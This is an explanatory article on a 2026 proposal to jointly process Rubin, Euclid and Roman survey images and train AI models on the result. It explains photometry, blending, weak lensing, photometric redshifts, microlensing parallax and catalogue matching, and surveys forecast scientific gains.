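# The proposal to combine the Rubin, Euclid and Roman telescopes using AI

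## The three telescopes and the August 2026 proposal

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, the European space telescope Euclid and NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope each carry out a survey, a planned programme of photographing a large part of the sky, patch by patch, over several years. The three surveys cover overlapping areas of sky but have separate sponsors, software and archives. On 18 August 2026, 27 researchers posted *The Cross-Survey Decade* (Rau, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026), which calls for common software, data, computing and staff so that astronomers can process the images from all three telescopes together and train AI models on the result.

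Gioia Rau, the corresponding author, works at Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that directs donors' money towards science. Rau previously worked at Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to a Schmidt Sciences staff page. The 26 co-authors include Tony Tyson, Rubin's chief scientist, and Leanne Guy of the Rubin Observatory, so the group has first-hand knowledge of these projects. Its members also belong to the institutions that would do the work if it were funded, which matters a little because the paper is a call for support and reports no new measurements. Only two of the 27 give an address in Europe, although Euclid is a European telescope. Most of the paper's examples pair Rubin with Roman, and Euclid appears mainly as the starting point because its data already exist.

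The idea dates back to at least 2019, when Ranga-Ram Chary, now one of the paper's 27 authors, and others asked the US decadal survey, which sets American astronomers' priorities for the next ten years, to back joint processing of images from the same three telescopes. Other groups wrote reports on pairing Rubin with Euclid and Rubin with Roman. Rau and colleagues think the case has been made, but that the "infrastructure to act on it" has never followed.

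### What "combining" means

Scientific American used the term AI "supertelescope" in its November 2026 report on the proposal. The word does not appear in the paper, and it could easily mislead because astronomers can make several telescopes act as one. In radio interferometry, the subject of CSIRO's *The biggest telescope you’ll never see* (2026), they combine many small antennas into the equivalent of a much larger instrument. The antennas record the radio waves themselves, with precise timing, so combining the waves gives detail as fine as that from a single dish as wide as the distance between the antennas.

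The camera chips in Rubin, Euclid and Roman record how much light fell on each pixel, but not the timing of the light waves, so astronomers can only combine the recorded pictures. The combined data will therefore not show much finer detail than the sharpest of the three telescopes already records. The gains come from more colours, more exposures, and using a sharp picture to interpret a blurred one.

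The distance between the telescopes has one use, which is measuring how far away asteroids are. Roman is about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, so an asteroid 15 million kilometres away can appear in positions nearly six degrees apart when seen from Roman and from Chile, and astronomers can calculate its distance from that shift. The telescopes have to observe the asteroid at about the same time for this to work. Most of the other work can be done later with stored images, and Rau and colleagues point out that joint processing for purposes such as cosmology needs no change in how the telescopes observe.

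The August 2026 proposal makes four requests, one of which concerns AI. The first is for joint processing of the images pixel by pixel, with ways of checking the output, because the methods exist but nobody has run them on a whole survey. The second is for a large, uniform dataset for training AI, in which every measurement includes its uncertainty and a record of its origin. The third is for common access to the data. At present, an astronomer who wants matching cut-outs of one galaxy must log in to separate archives, reconcile their coordinate conventions and do the matching by hand. The fourth is for long-term jobs for people who mainly produce shared tools instead of papers.

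Astronomers could build the joint processing, the access and the jobs without training any AI models. The training dataset depends on the joint processing. Large collections of matched astronomical data for AI already exist, but the measurements in this one would all come from one consistent treatment of the same sky. Most of the proposal is therefore difficult but familiar data engineering. The AI models would come afterwards, for tasks such as separating instrument faults from real objects among far more detections than people could inspect.

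The proposal gives an institutional reason why none of this exists. NASA is responsible for Roman, the European Space Agency (ESA) for Euclid, and the NSF and the US Department of Energy for Rubin. Each team is preparing what its sponsors requested, and no sponsor has requested the combination, even though the three telescopes represent more than $6 billion of public money.

The case for urgency rests on technical conventions, such as the grid of pixels onto which each survey maps its images. If the teams agree on these conventions now, they will need only some meetings and some code. If they diverge, someone may have to reprocess whole surveys. This is plausible, though the paper gives no figures for either option. If the scheme works for three telescopes, Rau and colleagues would extend it to other surveys, first to similar ones such as the infrared mission SPHEREx and the star-mapping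 satellite Gaia, and later to radio and X-ray observatories.

### The telescopes compared

The table gives rounded figures, several of them design values that the finished surveys may miss or exceed by a little.

| | Rubin | Euclid | Roman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Cerro Pachón, Chile | Space, about 1.5 million km from the Earth | Space, about 1.5 million km from the Earth |
| Main mirror | 8.4 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
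| Sky in one exposure | 9.6 square degrees | about 0.5 square degrees | 0.28 square degrees |
| Filters | Six, from the near-ultraviolet to the edge of the infrared | One broad visible band, three near-infrared | Eight, mostly near-infrared |
| Sharpness (width of a star's image) | about 0.7 arcseconds | about 0.15 arcseconds in visible light, coarser in the near-infrared | 0.1 to 0.15 arcseconds |
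| Survey area | about 18,000 square degrees | about 14,000 square degrees | about 5,000 square degrees for the widest of its surveys |
| Depth (faintest magnitude) | about 27 in red light, after ten years | about 26 in visible light and 24.5 in the near-infrared; about 27 and 26 in the deep fields | about 26 in the near-infrared |
| Start | Survey began 30 June 2026 | Launched July 2023, survey began February 2024 | First images released 7 December 2026 |

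The full Moon covers about a fifth of a square degree, so one Rubin exposure covers the area of about 45 Moons and one Roman exposure a little more than one. The whole sky is about 41,000 square degrees. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, roughly the width of a one-euro coin seen from nearly five kilometres away. A larger magnitude means a fainter object, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The naked eye can see objects to about magnitude 6, and an object at magnitude 27 is about 250 million times fainter than that.

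Rubin has by far the largest mirror and the widest view, and it returns to the same areas of sky repeatedly. But it observes through the atmosphere, which blurs its images and blocks much of the infrared. Bright commercial satellites also threaten its view, according to *'It's more than a hope, it's a guarantee'*, an interview with Tyson (Specktor, 2026). Euclid and Roman operate above the atmosphere and produce images several times sharper than Rubin's. Euclid covers far more sky than Roman, but Roman's images are deeper and, in the near-infrared, also much sharper.

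The three telescopes' survey areas overlap partly by design and partly by luck. Rubin covers the southern sky. Euclid's main survey avoids the crowded band of the Milky Way and spans both hemispheres, so only its southern part overlaps with Rubin's. Most of Roman's widest survey lies within Rubin's area, and Roman's deepest tier lies inside Rubin's Deep Drilling Fields, a handful of patches that Rubin observes much more often than the rest. Rau and colleagues put the total overlap at thousands of square degrees.

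The proposal suggests a first trial on a far smaller area, the Euclid Deep Field South, where all three surveys overlap. Another candidate is COSMOS, a field in the constellation Sextans that many telescopes have already studied. The Rubin Observatory has released a deep image of COSMOS with about 1.7 billion pixels.

### Where the three projects stand in early December 2026

Rubin's ten-year survey, the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST), began five months ago. The observatory will use a 3,200-megapixel camera to cover the southern sky about every three days (Rabie, 2026, *Rubin Observatory Begins Its 10-Year Survey of the Universe*), taking hundreds of images a night (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *The largest digital camera ever built begins decade-long survey of the universe*). Astronomers have been practising on preview data from before the survey. The first full release of survey images and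 measurements has not yet happened.

Euclid is further along. On 12 November 2026 the mission published the first part of its first main data release, which Aussel (2026) describes in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*. It contains images, spectra and measurements of about a billion objects, from 1,975 square degrees of the wide survey and 77 of the deep fields. Leroy and Escoffier (2026), in *Télescope spatial Euclid*, put this at 14% of the whole programme.

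The release omits the galaxy shape measurements that cosmologists need, which will follow in June 2027. The cosmology blogger telescoper (2026) concluded in *Euclid DR1-Foundation* that no official cosmology results from this release can appear before the middle of 2027. Until then, researchers will have no official Euclid shape measurements against which to judge whether joint processing is an improvement.

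When the 27 authors posted their paper, Roman was still on the ground, with launch planned for no earlier than 30 August. By September NASA had shown a first test image from the telescope's 300-megapixel camera (Live Science, *'We are on our way to groundbreaking science'*). The first images other than tests came on 7 December, when NASA released seven views (Taveau, 2026, *NASA Releases First Images From Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope*) at the American Geophysical Union's meeting in San Francisco (Smith, 2026, *NASA Rejoices in First Images from Roman Space Telescope*). CBS News reported that the $4.3 billion telescope was working almost flawlessly as it began its programme (*NASA unveils stunning "first light" images from the Roman Space Telescope*, 2026).

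All three telescopes are therefore running, slightly earlier than the paper's "by 2027". Roman has hardly any survey data yet, so its team can still change its data conventions with little work. Euclid's team has already published data covering about 2,000 square degrees in its own format, and would have to reprocess that data to match a common standard.

### From a picture to a measurement

Most of the technical terms in this field relate to turning pictures of the sky into numbers. A single example is enough to introduce nearly all of them. Suppose a faint galaxy lies in the Euclid Deep Field South, where all three telescopes can photograph it.

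The end product is a catalogue, a table in which each row lists the measurements a survey team has extracted from its images for one object. Euclid's November release has around a billion rows. Two of the most basic entries are a galaxy's position, measured by astrometry, and its brightness, measured by photometry. At its simplest, photometry means adding up the light in the pixels the galaxy covers and subtracting the glow of the sky behind it.

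The galaxy looks blurred in a Rubin image. A star is so distant that it should appear as a point, but the air and the telescope's optics spread its light into a soft spot about 0.7 arcseconds wide. This spot is the point-spread function, or PSF, and everything else in the image, including the galaxy, is blurred in the same way. The PSF changes from one exposure to the next, and even from the middle of an image to its corner. Euclid and Roman have much smaller and steadier PSFs.

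When two galaxies appear half an arcsecond apart, Euclid's visible-light camera shows two objects, but Rubin shows one lopsided smudge. A program that takes the smudge for a single galaxy will get the brightness, position and shape wrong. Astronomers call this overlap blending, and they call working out how much of the light belongs to each object deblending. Rubin's survey will detect so many faint galaxies that blending will affect more than half of its sources at full depth, according to earlier work that Rau and colleagues cite.

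To reach that depth, Rubin's team will align many exposures of the same sky and add them into one image, called a coadd. With 100 exposures, the galaxy's light adds up 100-fold, while the random noise grows only by the square root of 100, or tenfold. The coadd can therefore show objects about ten times fainter than one exposure can, a gain of 2.5 magnitudes. Aligning the exposures requires choosing a common pixel grid, much as a mapmaker has to choose a projection. Agreeing on this grid is the proposal's highest priority among the conventions for the surveys to share. If two surveys choose different grids, someone has to resample one set of images to match the other, which takes computing time and mixes noise between neighboring pixels.

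Astronomers estimate the galaxy's distance from its colours. The expansion of the universe stretches the galaxy's light on its way to us, so the light arrives at a wavelength (1 + *z*) times longer, where *z* is the redshift. The surest way to measure redshift is to spread the light into a spectrum, but that is too slow for billions of faint galaxies. A photometric redshift is an estimate based on a galaxy's brightness in a few filters. Many galaxies are much fainter at wavelengths shorter than about 400 nanometres than at longer ones. At a redshift of 1, this drop in brightness appears at 800 nanometres, within the range of Rubin's filters. At a redshift of 2, it appears at 1,200 nanometres, which Euclid and Roman can record but Rubin cannot.

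The method can also misplace a galaxy by billions of light years. Hydrogen between the galaxies causes another step, at about 122 nanometres. For a galaxy at redshift 3, that step appears at about 486 nanometres, almost exactly where the 400-nanometre step appears for a nearby galaxy at redshift 0.2. With optical filters alone, a program can confuse the two. Near-infrared measurements help to tell them apart.

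Euclid has the opposite problem because it has a single broad filter for all visible light, and its scientists already get colours from ground-based telescopes. Maui Now's *From Haleakalā and Maunakea to deep space* (2026) describes how University of Hawaiʻi astronomers use telescopes on two Hawaiian mountains to collect galaxy colours for Euclid's three-dimensional map. Some combining of data from different telescopes is therefore already routine, but Rau and colleagues want to combine the data more deeply.

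The hardest measurement is of shape. Matter between us and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light and slightly stretches its image, an effect called weak lensing. The amount of stretching is the shear. A shear of 1% would turn a round dinner plate 25 centimetres across into an oval half a centimetre longer one way than the other. Nobody can detect that in a single galaxy, because galaxies are not round to begin with. Their own elongations are around 30 times larger than a 1% shear, but they point in random directions, so they average out over many galaxies. With *N* galaxies the leftover scatter is roughly 0.3/√*N*. It takes about 900 galaxies to reduce the scatter to the size of a 1% shear, and 90,000 to measure that shear to within a tenth of its value.

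Averaging does not, however, remove an error that affects every galaxy in the same way. If the computer's model of Rubin's PSF is slightly too round, all the galaxies in that part of the image will be measured as a little too long in the same direction, and averaging a million of them will leave the same error as averaging a thousand. This is called a systematic error. Surveys this large will have very little random scatter left, so systematic errors are likely to limit what cosmologists can learn from them. Combining surveys can expose such errors, but it can also introduce new ones.

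Astronomers can use one telescope's images to help with another's in simple or more complex ways. Suppose the galaxy appears clearly in Euclid's catalogue but is too faint for Rubin's software to pick out. In forced photometry, an astronomer takes Euclid's position and measures whatever light Rubin recorded at that spot. Even a near-zero measurement is useful, since it shows that the galaxy is very red or very faint in visible light.

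Joint pixel-level processing goes much further. A program starts with one description of that patch of sky, say two galaxies with certain positions, shapes and colours. It blurs this description with each telescope's PSF, predicts what each camera should have recorded, and compares the predictions with the actual pixels from all the surveys at once. It then adjusts the description until the predictions fit. Merging the finished catalogues takes far less computing, but each catalogue already lists the smudge as either one galaxy or two, based on that survey's data alone.

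A foundation model is an AI model trained on a large and varied dataset and then adapted to many tasks. AstroCLIP, an example in the proposal, learned from images and spectra of the same galaxies. After modest extra training, such a model could estimate a galaxy's redshift from its image or find similar galaxies.

If a star in the galaxy explodes as a supernova, it will brighten over two or three weeks and fade over some months. Anything that appears or changes brightness quickly in this way is called a transient. Rubin's software compares each new image with an older one of the same place and sends out an alert for every difference it finds, potentially millions a night. That is too many for any astronomer to read, so services known as alert brokers receive the stream, classify the events and pass on the ones that a given group of astronomers has asked for, sometimes with only hours left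 to point another telescope at them. Roman will have its own public alert stream. Several brokers already handle Rubin's stream and are starting to bring in Roman's events, but Rau and colleagues found that neither project is responsible for merging the two streams.

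## What the combined data could measure

Nearly every figure for what astronomers would gain by combining the three surveys is a prediction. Some come from statistical forecasts, in which researchers assume a survey's area, depth and errors and calculate how precisely it could measure a given quantity. Others come from simulations, in which researchers invent a catalogue of galaxies or stars, add realistic noise and check how well their software recovers what they put in. Only a few supporting facts, such as how often galaxies overlap in deep images, come from real data.

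### Dark energy

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. They describe it by its equation of state, *w*, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy is a fixed property of empty space, *w* has always been −1. To test this, cosmologists often write *w*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ *z*/(1 + *z*), where *w*₀ is the value today and *w*ₐ measures how much it has changed since early times. A fixed property of space would give *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0.

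Weak lensing helps measure *w* because dark energy slows the growth of the clumps of matter that cause the shear. Cosmologists sort galaxies into slices by redshift and compare the shear between slices, so a galaxy with a badly wrong redshift ends up in the wrong slice and skews its average shear. Suppose that, in one patch of sky, nearby galaxies have a shear of 0.1% and distant ones 1%. If one in twenty galaxies in the nearby slice is actually distant, the slice's average shear is 0.145% instead of 0.1%.

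Rubin is prone to such mistakes because its filters stop at the edge of the infrared. *Photometric Redshifts with the LSST II* (Graham, Connolly and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated galaxy catalogue to estimate how much the space telescopes would help. For galaxies beyond redshift 1, adding two of Euclid's near-infrared filters cut the share of gross errors by about 40% and the ordinary scatter by about 20%. Adding four of Roman's filters cut the scatter by at least half beyond redshift 1.5, and left gross errors in only about 2% of all galaxies. Deeper visible-light images generally reduced the scatter more than extra filters did, but only extra filters greatly reduced the gross errors, which makes sense because a colour that fits more than one redshift can remain ambiguous even when measured more precisely. *The Whole is Greater than the Sum of the Parts* (Jain, Spergel and colleagues,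 2015) had earlier forecast similar gains for Roman.

In a simulation in *Maximizing the scientific return of Roman and Rubin* (Bianco, Blum and colleagues, 2024), adding even one Roman filter clearly improved redshift estimates. The software estimated each galaxy's redshift from galaxies of similar colour in the same simulated catalogue, so it always had a suitable reference set. Real reference sets come from spectra and have gaps among the faintest galaxies, so the real gains may be smaller.

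Roman's main cosmology survey will also require Rubin's visible-light photometry to meet its objectives, according to the *Roman Observations Time Allocation Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (Zasowski, Jha and colleagues, 2025). But Rau and colleagues say that Roman's default photometric redshifts use Roman data alone. They say that missions have at times been unable to commit to products that rely on another agency's data.

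Cosmologists compare surveys using a score called the figure of merit. It equals 1/√(det *C*), where *C* is the covariance matrix of *w*₀ and *w*ₐ, which records how uncertain the two are and how strongly their errors are linked. On a graph of *w*₀ against *w*ₐ, the data rule out everything outside a small oval, and halving the oval's area doubles the score. *Optimizing the Roman HLWAS*, a white paper by Eifler, Hirata and colleagues on Roman's widest survey, compares three cases. The galaxy totals below follow from the densities assumed in the paper.

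| Forecast survey | Area (square degrees) | Galaxies with usable shapes | Figure of merit (Rubin alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin alone, after ten years | 18,000 | about 1.7 billion | 1 |
| Roman in four near-infrared filters, with Rubin's colours | 2,000 | about 0.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Roman in one wide near-infrared filter, with Rubin's colours | 18,000 | about 2.8 billion | 2.4 |

The 0.44 is the score for the 2,000 square degrees analysed alone, a ninth of Rubin's area, so it does not mean that Roman would make Rubin's result worse. A score of 2.4 would mean uncertainties on *w*₀ and *w*ₐ about 35% smaller, if both shrank equally. That gain combines the effects of more galaxies, better shapes and better redshifts, which the forecast does not separate.

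Sources are inconsistent about how much telescope time the 2.4 figure requires. The figure comes from *Cosmology with the Wide-Field Infrared Survey Telescope* (2020), whose title uses Roman's former name. The paper's abstract links the figure to a five-month survey, but also says the team calculated the constraints on dark energy for a 1.5-year survey. Eifler and colleagues' white paper gives about 1.5 years, which is probably right.

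These forecasts depend heavily on the errors they assume. Of the 56 quantities that Eifler and colleagues let vary, 49 describe measurement errors and the astrophysics of galaxies, and only seven describe the universe as a whole. A later forecast, *Cosmology from weak lensing, galaxy clustering, CMB lensing and tSZ* (2024), tested the effect of larger errors than expected. A 10,000-square-degree Roman survey in one filter scored 269, against 64 for the 2,000-square-degree design. Tripling the wide survey's systematic errors reduced its score to 178, still nearly three times the smaller survey's score. The preference for a wide survey therefore seems fairly robust, although such a test can only include kinds of error that researchers have anticipated.

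### Supernovae

A Type Ia supernova is the explosion of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun. After some corrections, these explosions have nearly the same peak brightness, so astronomers can work out the distance to one from how faint it looks. They can then compare the distances with the redshifts to trace how the universe has expanded over time, which gives another measurement of *w*.

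Rubin will find most of its supernovae at moderate distances. Rose, Aldering and colleagues (2021), in *Synergies between Vera C. Rubin Observatory, Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, and Euclid*, expected more than 300,000 at redshifts of about 0.3 to 0.4 from its wide survey, and more than 10,000 out to about redshift 1 from its Deep Drilling Fields. Roman will find far fewer but will reach beyond redshift 2. Zasowski and colleagues expect about 14,300 well-measured ones from the survey they recommended. Rose and colleagues estimated that a combined analysis would have up to twice the figure of merit of separate ones. Roman's team also needs Rubin's supernovae at around redshift 0.5 to meet its own cosmology requirements.

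If Roman's brightness scale were off by 2% relative to Rubin's, Roman's supernovae would all appear about 1% too near or too far in the combined sample. Since they are the most distant supernovae in that sample, cosmologists could mistake the error for a change in dark energy. Rose and colleagues therefore want all three telescopes to observe the same standard stars and calibration fields.

Astronomers using Roman also have to distinguish very distant supernovae from nearer, intrinsically fainter explosions that look similar in the infrared. Rubin's images can help, because a nearer explosion would usually appear in them and a very distant supernova might not. At redshift 2, light that reaches Rubin's reddest filter, at about 1,000 nanometres, left the supernova at about 330 nanometres, in the ultraviolet, where Type Ia supernovae are faint. Light that Roman records at 1,600 nanometres left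 at about 530 nanometres, where they are bright. Rau and colleagues think this comparison is the only way to separate the most distant supernovae from the nearer ones, but they don't estimate how many it would identify.

A non-detection by Rubin is informative only if Rubin observed that position deeply enough at the right time. One exposure in red light reaches about magnitude 24. Combining ten years of exposures reveals much fainter objects, but almost all of those exposures will be taken before or after a supernova that shines for only a few weeks. Rose and colleagues ask for forced photometry of Rubin's images at the position of every Roman supernova, even those too faint for Rubin to detect. Astronomers could then combine the faint measurements from several nights.

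Dust can still mislead them, because it also blocks visible light while letting much of the infrared through. A redshift for the galaxy in which the star exploded would settle many cases, but Rose and colleagues expect a shortage of telescope time for the spectra needed to measure it. Rubin can help with only one of Roman's two supernova fields, because the other is too far north. The southern field, in the Euclid Deep Field South, contains about 40% of the area of Roman's wider supernova survey and 70% of the deeper one.

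### Free-floating planets

A free-floating planet orbits no star and gives off almost no light. Astronomers can detect one when it passes in front of a distant star, because the planet's gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for hours or days. This is called microlensing. How long the brightening lasts depends on the planet's mass, its distance and its motion across the sky, so a light, slow planet can produce the same signal as a heavy, fast one.

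Bachelet, Specht and colleagues (2022), in *Euclid-Roman joint microlensing survey*, explain how two telescopes could resolve this. The strength of a lens depends on its Einstein radius, *θ*<sub>E</sub>, roughly the angular distance within which it noticeably brightens the star behind it. The radius and the duration of the event are

*θ*<sub>E</sub> = √(*κMπ*<sub>rel</sub>) and *t*<sub>E</sub> = *θ*<sub>E</sub>/*μ*<sub>rel</sub>

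where *M* is the planet's mass, *μ*<sub>rel</sub> is its motion across the sky relative to the star, and *κ* is a constant, 8.144 milliarcseconds per solar mass. The quantity *π*<sub>rel</sub> depends on the distances. In milliarcseconds, it is 1/*D*<sub>L</sub> − 1/*D*<sub>S</sub>, with the distances to the lens and to the star in kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Rearranging gives the mass:

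*M* = *θ*<sub>E</sub>/(*κπ*<sub>E</sub>), where *π*<sub>E</sub> = *π*<sub>rel</sub>/*θ*<sub>E</sub>

Astronomers can measure *θ*<sub>E</sub> with one telescope if the planet passes almost directly in front of the star. The star's disc then blunts the peak of the brightening by an amount that depends on the disc's size relative to *θ*<sub>E</sub>, and the star's colour and brightness give its actual angular size. To measure *π*<sub>E</sub> for such a short event, astronomers need a second telescope some distance away, from which the planet lines up with the star at a slightly different time or passes it at a slightly different distance. Two vantage points therefore give the mass only when the star's disc also affects the signal.

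Bachelet and colleagues give the example of a planet with Jupiter's mass 4 kiloparsecs away, halfway to the star. This gives *π*<sub>rel</sub> = 0.125 milliarcseconds and *θ*<sub>E</sub> = 0.031 milliarcseconds. If the planet moves by 4 milliarcseconds a year, *t*<sub>E</sub> is just under three days. Euclid and Roman can be up to 600,000 kilometres apart. If they are separated by that distance along the planet's path, they record the peak brightness about an hour apart. Astronomers would calculate *π*<sub>E</sub> ≈ 4 from the delay. The mass is then 0.031/(8.144 × 4), or about 0.00095 of the Sun's mass, which is Jupiter's mass.

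To predict how often this would work, Bachelet and colleagues simulated a year in which Euclid joined Roman for two 30-day periods. With ten free-floating Earth-mass planets per star, the telescopes would detect about 130, measure *π*<sub>E</sub> for 110 and obtain direct masses for about 30. With two Jupiter-mass planets per star, they would detect about 490 but obtain direct masses for fewer than 20, because a larger Einstein radius makes the effect of the star's disc harder to see. Ten Earth-mass planets per star is a generous assumption, at the upper end of what an earlier ground-based survey suggested. Scaling the results down to one per star gives about 13 detections and three direct masses a year.

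Euclid's main survey does not include the crowded centre of the Galaxy, where Roman will look for these events, so the joint observations would need extra Euclid time, probably late in its mission. Euclid would have to observe each event as it happens, because microlensing events do not repeat. Rubin is 1.5 million kilometres from Roman, so the delay between them would be longer, nearly three hours in the example above. But Rubin cannot observe in daylight or through cloud, and it measures brightness less precisely.

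One part of the proposal needs only about seven hours of Euclid images and no simultaneous observing. The images, taken years before Roman's, would show many stars before they line up. This would help in studying planets that orbit stars, because the lensing star is often bright enough to see separately from the star behind it. In a simulation of 432 events with fairly bright lensing stars, Bachelet and colleagues recovered the lensing star's brightness to within 0.1 magnitudes in 42% of cases and the two stars' relative motion to within 10% in 29%. Zasowski and colleagues list early Euclid images among the outside data that will benefit Roman's survey of this region.

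### Asteroids and more distant bodies

For asteroids and other bodies in the solar system, the useful baseline is the distance between Roman and the Earth, about 0.01 astronomical units (au), where one au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If the baseline is at right angles to the line of sight, an object *d* au away appears to shift by 0.01/*d* radians. An asteroid 0.5 au away shifts by about 1.15 degrees between Roman and Rubin, more than twice the width of the full Moon. A body 40 au away, about as far as Pluto, shifts by about 52 arcseconds. It would shift by less than half an arcsecond between two observatories on opposite sides of the Earth.

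If astronomers measured the shift to within 0.1 arcseconds, they would know the asteroid's distance to within about 1,800 kilometres and that of the body at 40 au to within about 0.2%. With a single observatory, they usually have to follow an object for days or weeks to work out its distance this precisely from its path.

Even nearly simultaneous images need accurate times. If the asteroid moves across the sky by one degree a day, it covers 2.5 arcseconds in a minute, so an uncorrected one-minute error in the time between the two images would make the calculated distance wrong by about 45,000 kilometres. Timing errors matter less for the body at 40 au because it moves by only about 3 arcseconds an hour.

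The size of the shift also depends on an object's direction. Roman is on the far side of the Earth from the Sun, so anything directly opposite the Sun lies along the line between the two telescopes and hardly shifts. That part of the sky is also highest at midnight, when Rubin observes best. Roman's sunshield keeps it pointing roughly at right angles to the Sun, where the shift is largest, so joint measurements would mostly fall near the beginning or end of Rubin's night. Rau and colleagues mention asteroids that might hit the Earth as an application, but do not forecast how many orbits would be known more accurately.

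### Crowded stars and faint dwarf galaxies

Most of the Milky Way's stars lie in a flat disc, and in Rubin's images of the disc's plane they are so crowded that they blur together. Dust hides many others. Bianco and colleagues say dust dims red light from the Galactic centre by about 20 magnitudes, a factor of 100 million, but dims light in Roman's widest near-infrared filter by only about 5 magnitudes, a factor of 100. They estimate that Sun-like stars near the centre would be barely detectable in Rubin's reddest filter after ten years of observations, but that a short Roman exposure would detect them with at least ten times the signal-to-noise ratio.

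Rubin will observe the busiest parts of the Galactic plane about 85 times a year, according to the *Roman Galactic Plane Survey Definition Committee Report* (2025), while Roman's survey there will take only about a month in total. *Synergies between Roman Galactic Plane Survey and other major surveys* (Kruszyńska, Street and colleagues, 2024) describes what astronomers could do with both. For instance, they could measure the distances to RR Lyrae stars, which are old stars whose pulsation period is a guide to their true brightness. Rubin can measure the period, but crowding makes its measurement of their average brightness unreliable. Roman can measure the average brightness, and the two measurements together give the distance. Roman could also help identify black holes that Rubin detects by microlensing, because a sharp image can show whether the lens is an ordinary star.

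One visit by Roman would be enough for many of these purposes, although variable stars would ideally be imaged by both telescopes within a day. Kruszyńska and colleagues do not forecast the size of the gain. In the most crowded areas, the gain will also depend on processing the pixels together, because matching the two finished catalogues there is ambiguous.

The smallest dwarf galaxies around the Milky Way contain so few stars that they appear only as a slight excess of faint stars in one patch of sky. Rubin will detect those stars, but distant galaxies are far more common at that brightness, and the atmosphere blurs both into similar spots. Roman's images are sharp enough to tell many of the stars and galaxies apart.

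According to *A Path to an All-Sky Survey with Roman* (Han, Chiti and colleagues, 2026), a Roman survey to magnitude 25.5 would identify old stars of roughly the Sun's type as far as 200 kiloparsecs away, in the Milky Way's outer halo. These stars far outnumber red giants, which are easier to identify, so small galaxies would be easier to find. Han and colleagues expect a complete census of dwarf galaxies within that distance, but they do not predict how many there are. The census would require Roman to photograph far more sky than is currently planned.

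### How much sky Roman will share with Rubin

Most of these gains require both telescopes to have photographed the same part of the sky. In 2024 Bianco and colleagues proposed that Roman cover Rubin's main area in a single wide filter, F146. They estimated that this would take about five months, or four to ten depending on the filter and depth. In their calculation, Roman spends 30 seconds photographing each field and 70 seconds turning to the next one and settling.

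Much of Bianco and colleagues' argument concerned blending, the overlap of objects in an image. In images from the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey, which is shallower than Rubin's will be, 58% of galaxies overlap with another object. Software can recognise many of these blends, but not all. In a simulation that the team cites, 20–30% of the objects that Rubin would list as brighter than magnitude 25 appeared as two or more objects in Roman's images. Euclid can help with part of this problem, but its survey misses about half of Rubin's main area.

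Eifler and colleagues had reservations about relying on F146 for weak lensing. The filter lets through such a wide range of wavelengths that the blur from Roman's mirror is about twice as large at the red end as at the blue end. Astronomers measure this blur from stars, but galaxies differ from stars in colour, so the measured blur would not quite match theirs. This mismatch matters much less for separating blended objects or telling stars from galaxies. They recommended a compromise in which Roman would observe a wide area in one filter and a smaller area in several, and the smaller area would be used to calibrate the wider one.

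The plan that Zasowski and colleagues recommended in April 2025 follows this pattern. Roman's science operations centre, the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), describes it in *High-Latitude Wide-Area Survey* as the adopted plan, with only minor technical details left to settle. The wider part uses the narrower H filter instead of F146. The table compares the plan with the 2024 proposal and a new one from Han and colleagues.

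| | Area (square degrees) | Filters | Depth (magnitude) | Roman time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianco and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | about 18,000 | F146 | 25 to 25.5 | about 150 days |
| Adopted plan, medium tier | 2,415 | Three, plus spectra | 26.5 | about 440 days, including a small deep tier |
| Adopted plan, wide tier | 2,700 | H | 26.2 | 80 days |
| Han and colleagues' proposal, 2026 | 9,643 | H | 25.5 | 119 days |

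The adopted plan covers a little over a quarter of the area that Bianco and colleagues wanted, but more deeply. Zasowski and colleagues expect it to yield about 620 million galaxy shapes. The forecast with a figure of merit of 2.4 was based on about 2.8 billion shapes, so that figure of merit does not apply to the survey Roman will carry out. Roman will observe most of the wide tier late in its five-year mission, so the shared area will be small at first.

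Han and colleagues propose that Roman observe the rest of Rubin's area away from the Milky Way's plane. This would take 119 days, about 30% of the 389 days that Roman has set aside for other surveys. That is a large request, because up to 30 programmes will share those 389 days, at an average of 13 days each. Han and colleagues suggest starting with about 14 days within the first two years of observations, which would be enough to cover roughly 1,000 square degrees and triple Roman's early overlap with Rubin.

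## Three ways to combine the data

Astronomers can combine Rubin data with Euclid or Roman data in three ways. The simplest is to match the surveys' finished catalogues. Forced photometry measures brightness in one survey's images at the positions of objects found in another, and joint pixel-level processing fits the images from all the surveys at once. Each method takes more work than the one before, and Rau and colleagues accept that many projects need only catalogues, small image cut-outs or forced photometry.

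A pair of galaxies 0.3 arcseconds apart shows how the methods differ. Suppose their true brightnesses in one of Rubin's filters are 60 and 40, in arbitrary units. A space telescope with a blur of 0.15 arcseconds shows two galaxies, but Rubin, with a blur of 0.7 arcseconds, shows one object with a brightness of 100.

### Matching catalogues

A matching program takes each object in one catalogue and looks for the nearest object in the other, within a radius of perhaps 0.5 arcseconds. This takes little computation because the program needs only the positions, and existing software can handle catalogues of a billion objects.

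In the example, Rubin's catalogue places its single object at the pair's centre of light, 0.12 arcseconds from the brighter galaxy and 0.18 from the fainter one. The program therefore matches the object to the brighter galaxy and assigns that galaxy all 100 units instead of 60, which makes it 0.55 magnitudes too bright (2.5 log₁₀(100/60)). The fainter galaxy gets no Rubin measurement unless the program lets two galaxies share a match, in which case its measurement is a full magnitude too bright.

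Roman's near-infrared measurement would include only the brighter galaxy, so the galaxy's colour would appear 0.55 magnitudes too blue, and its photometric redshift could be badly wrong. More Rubin exposures would not help, because they would only measure the total of 100 more precisely.

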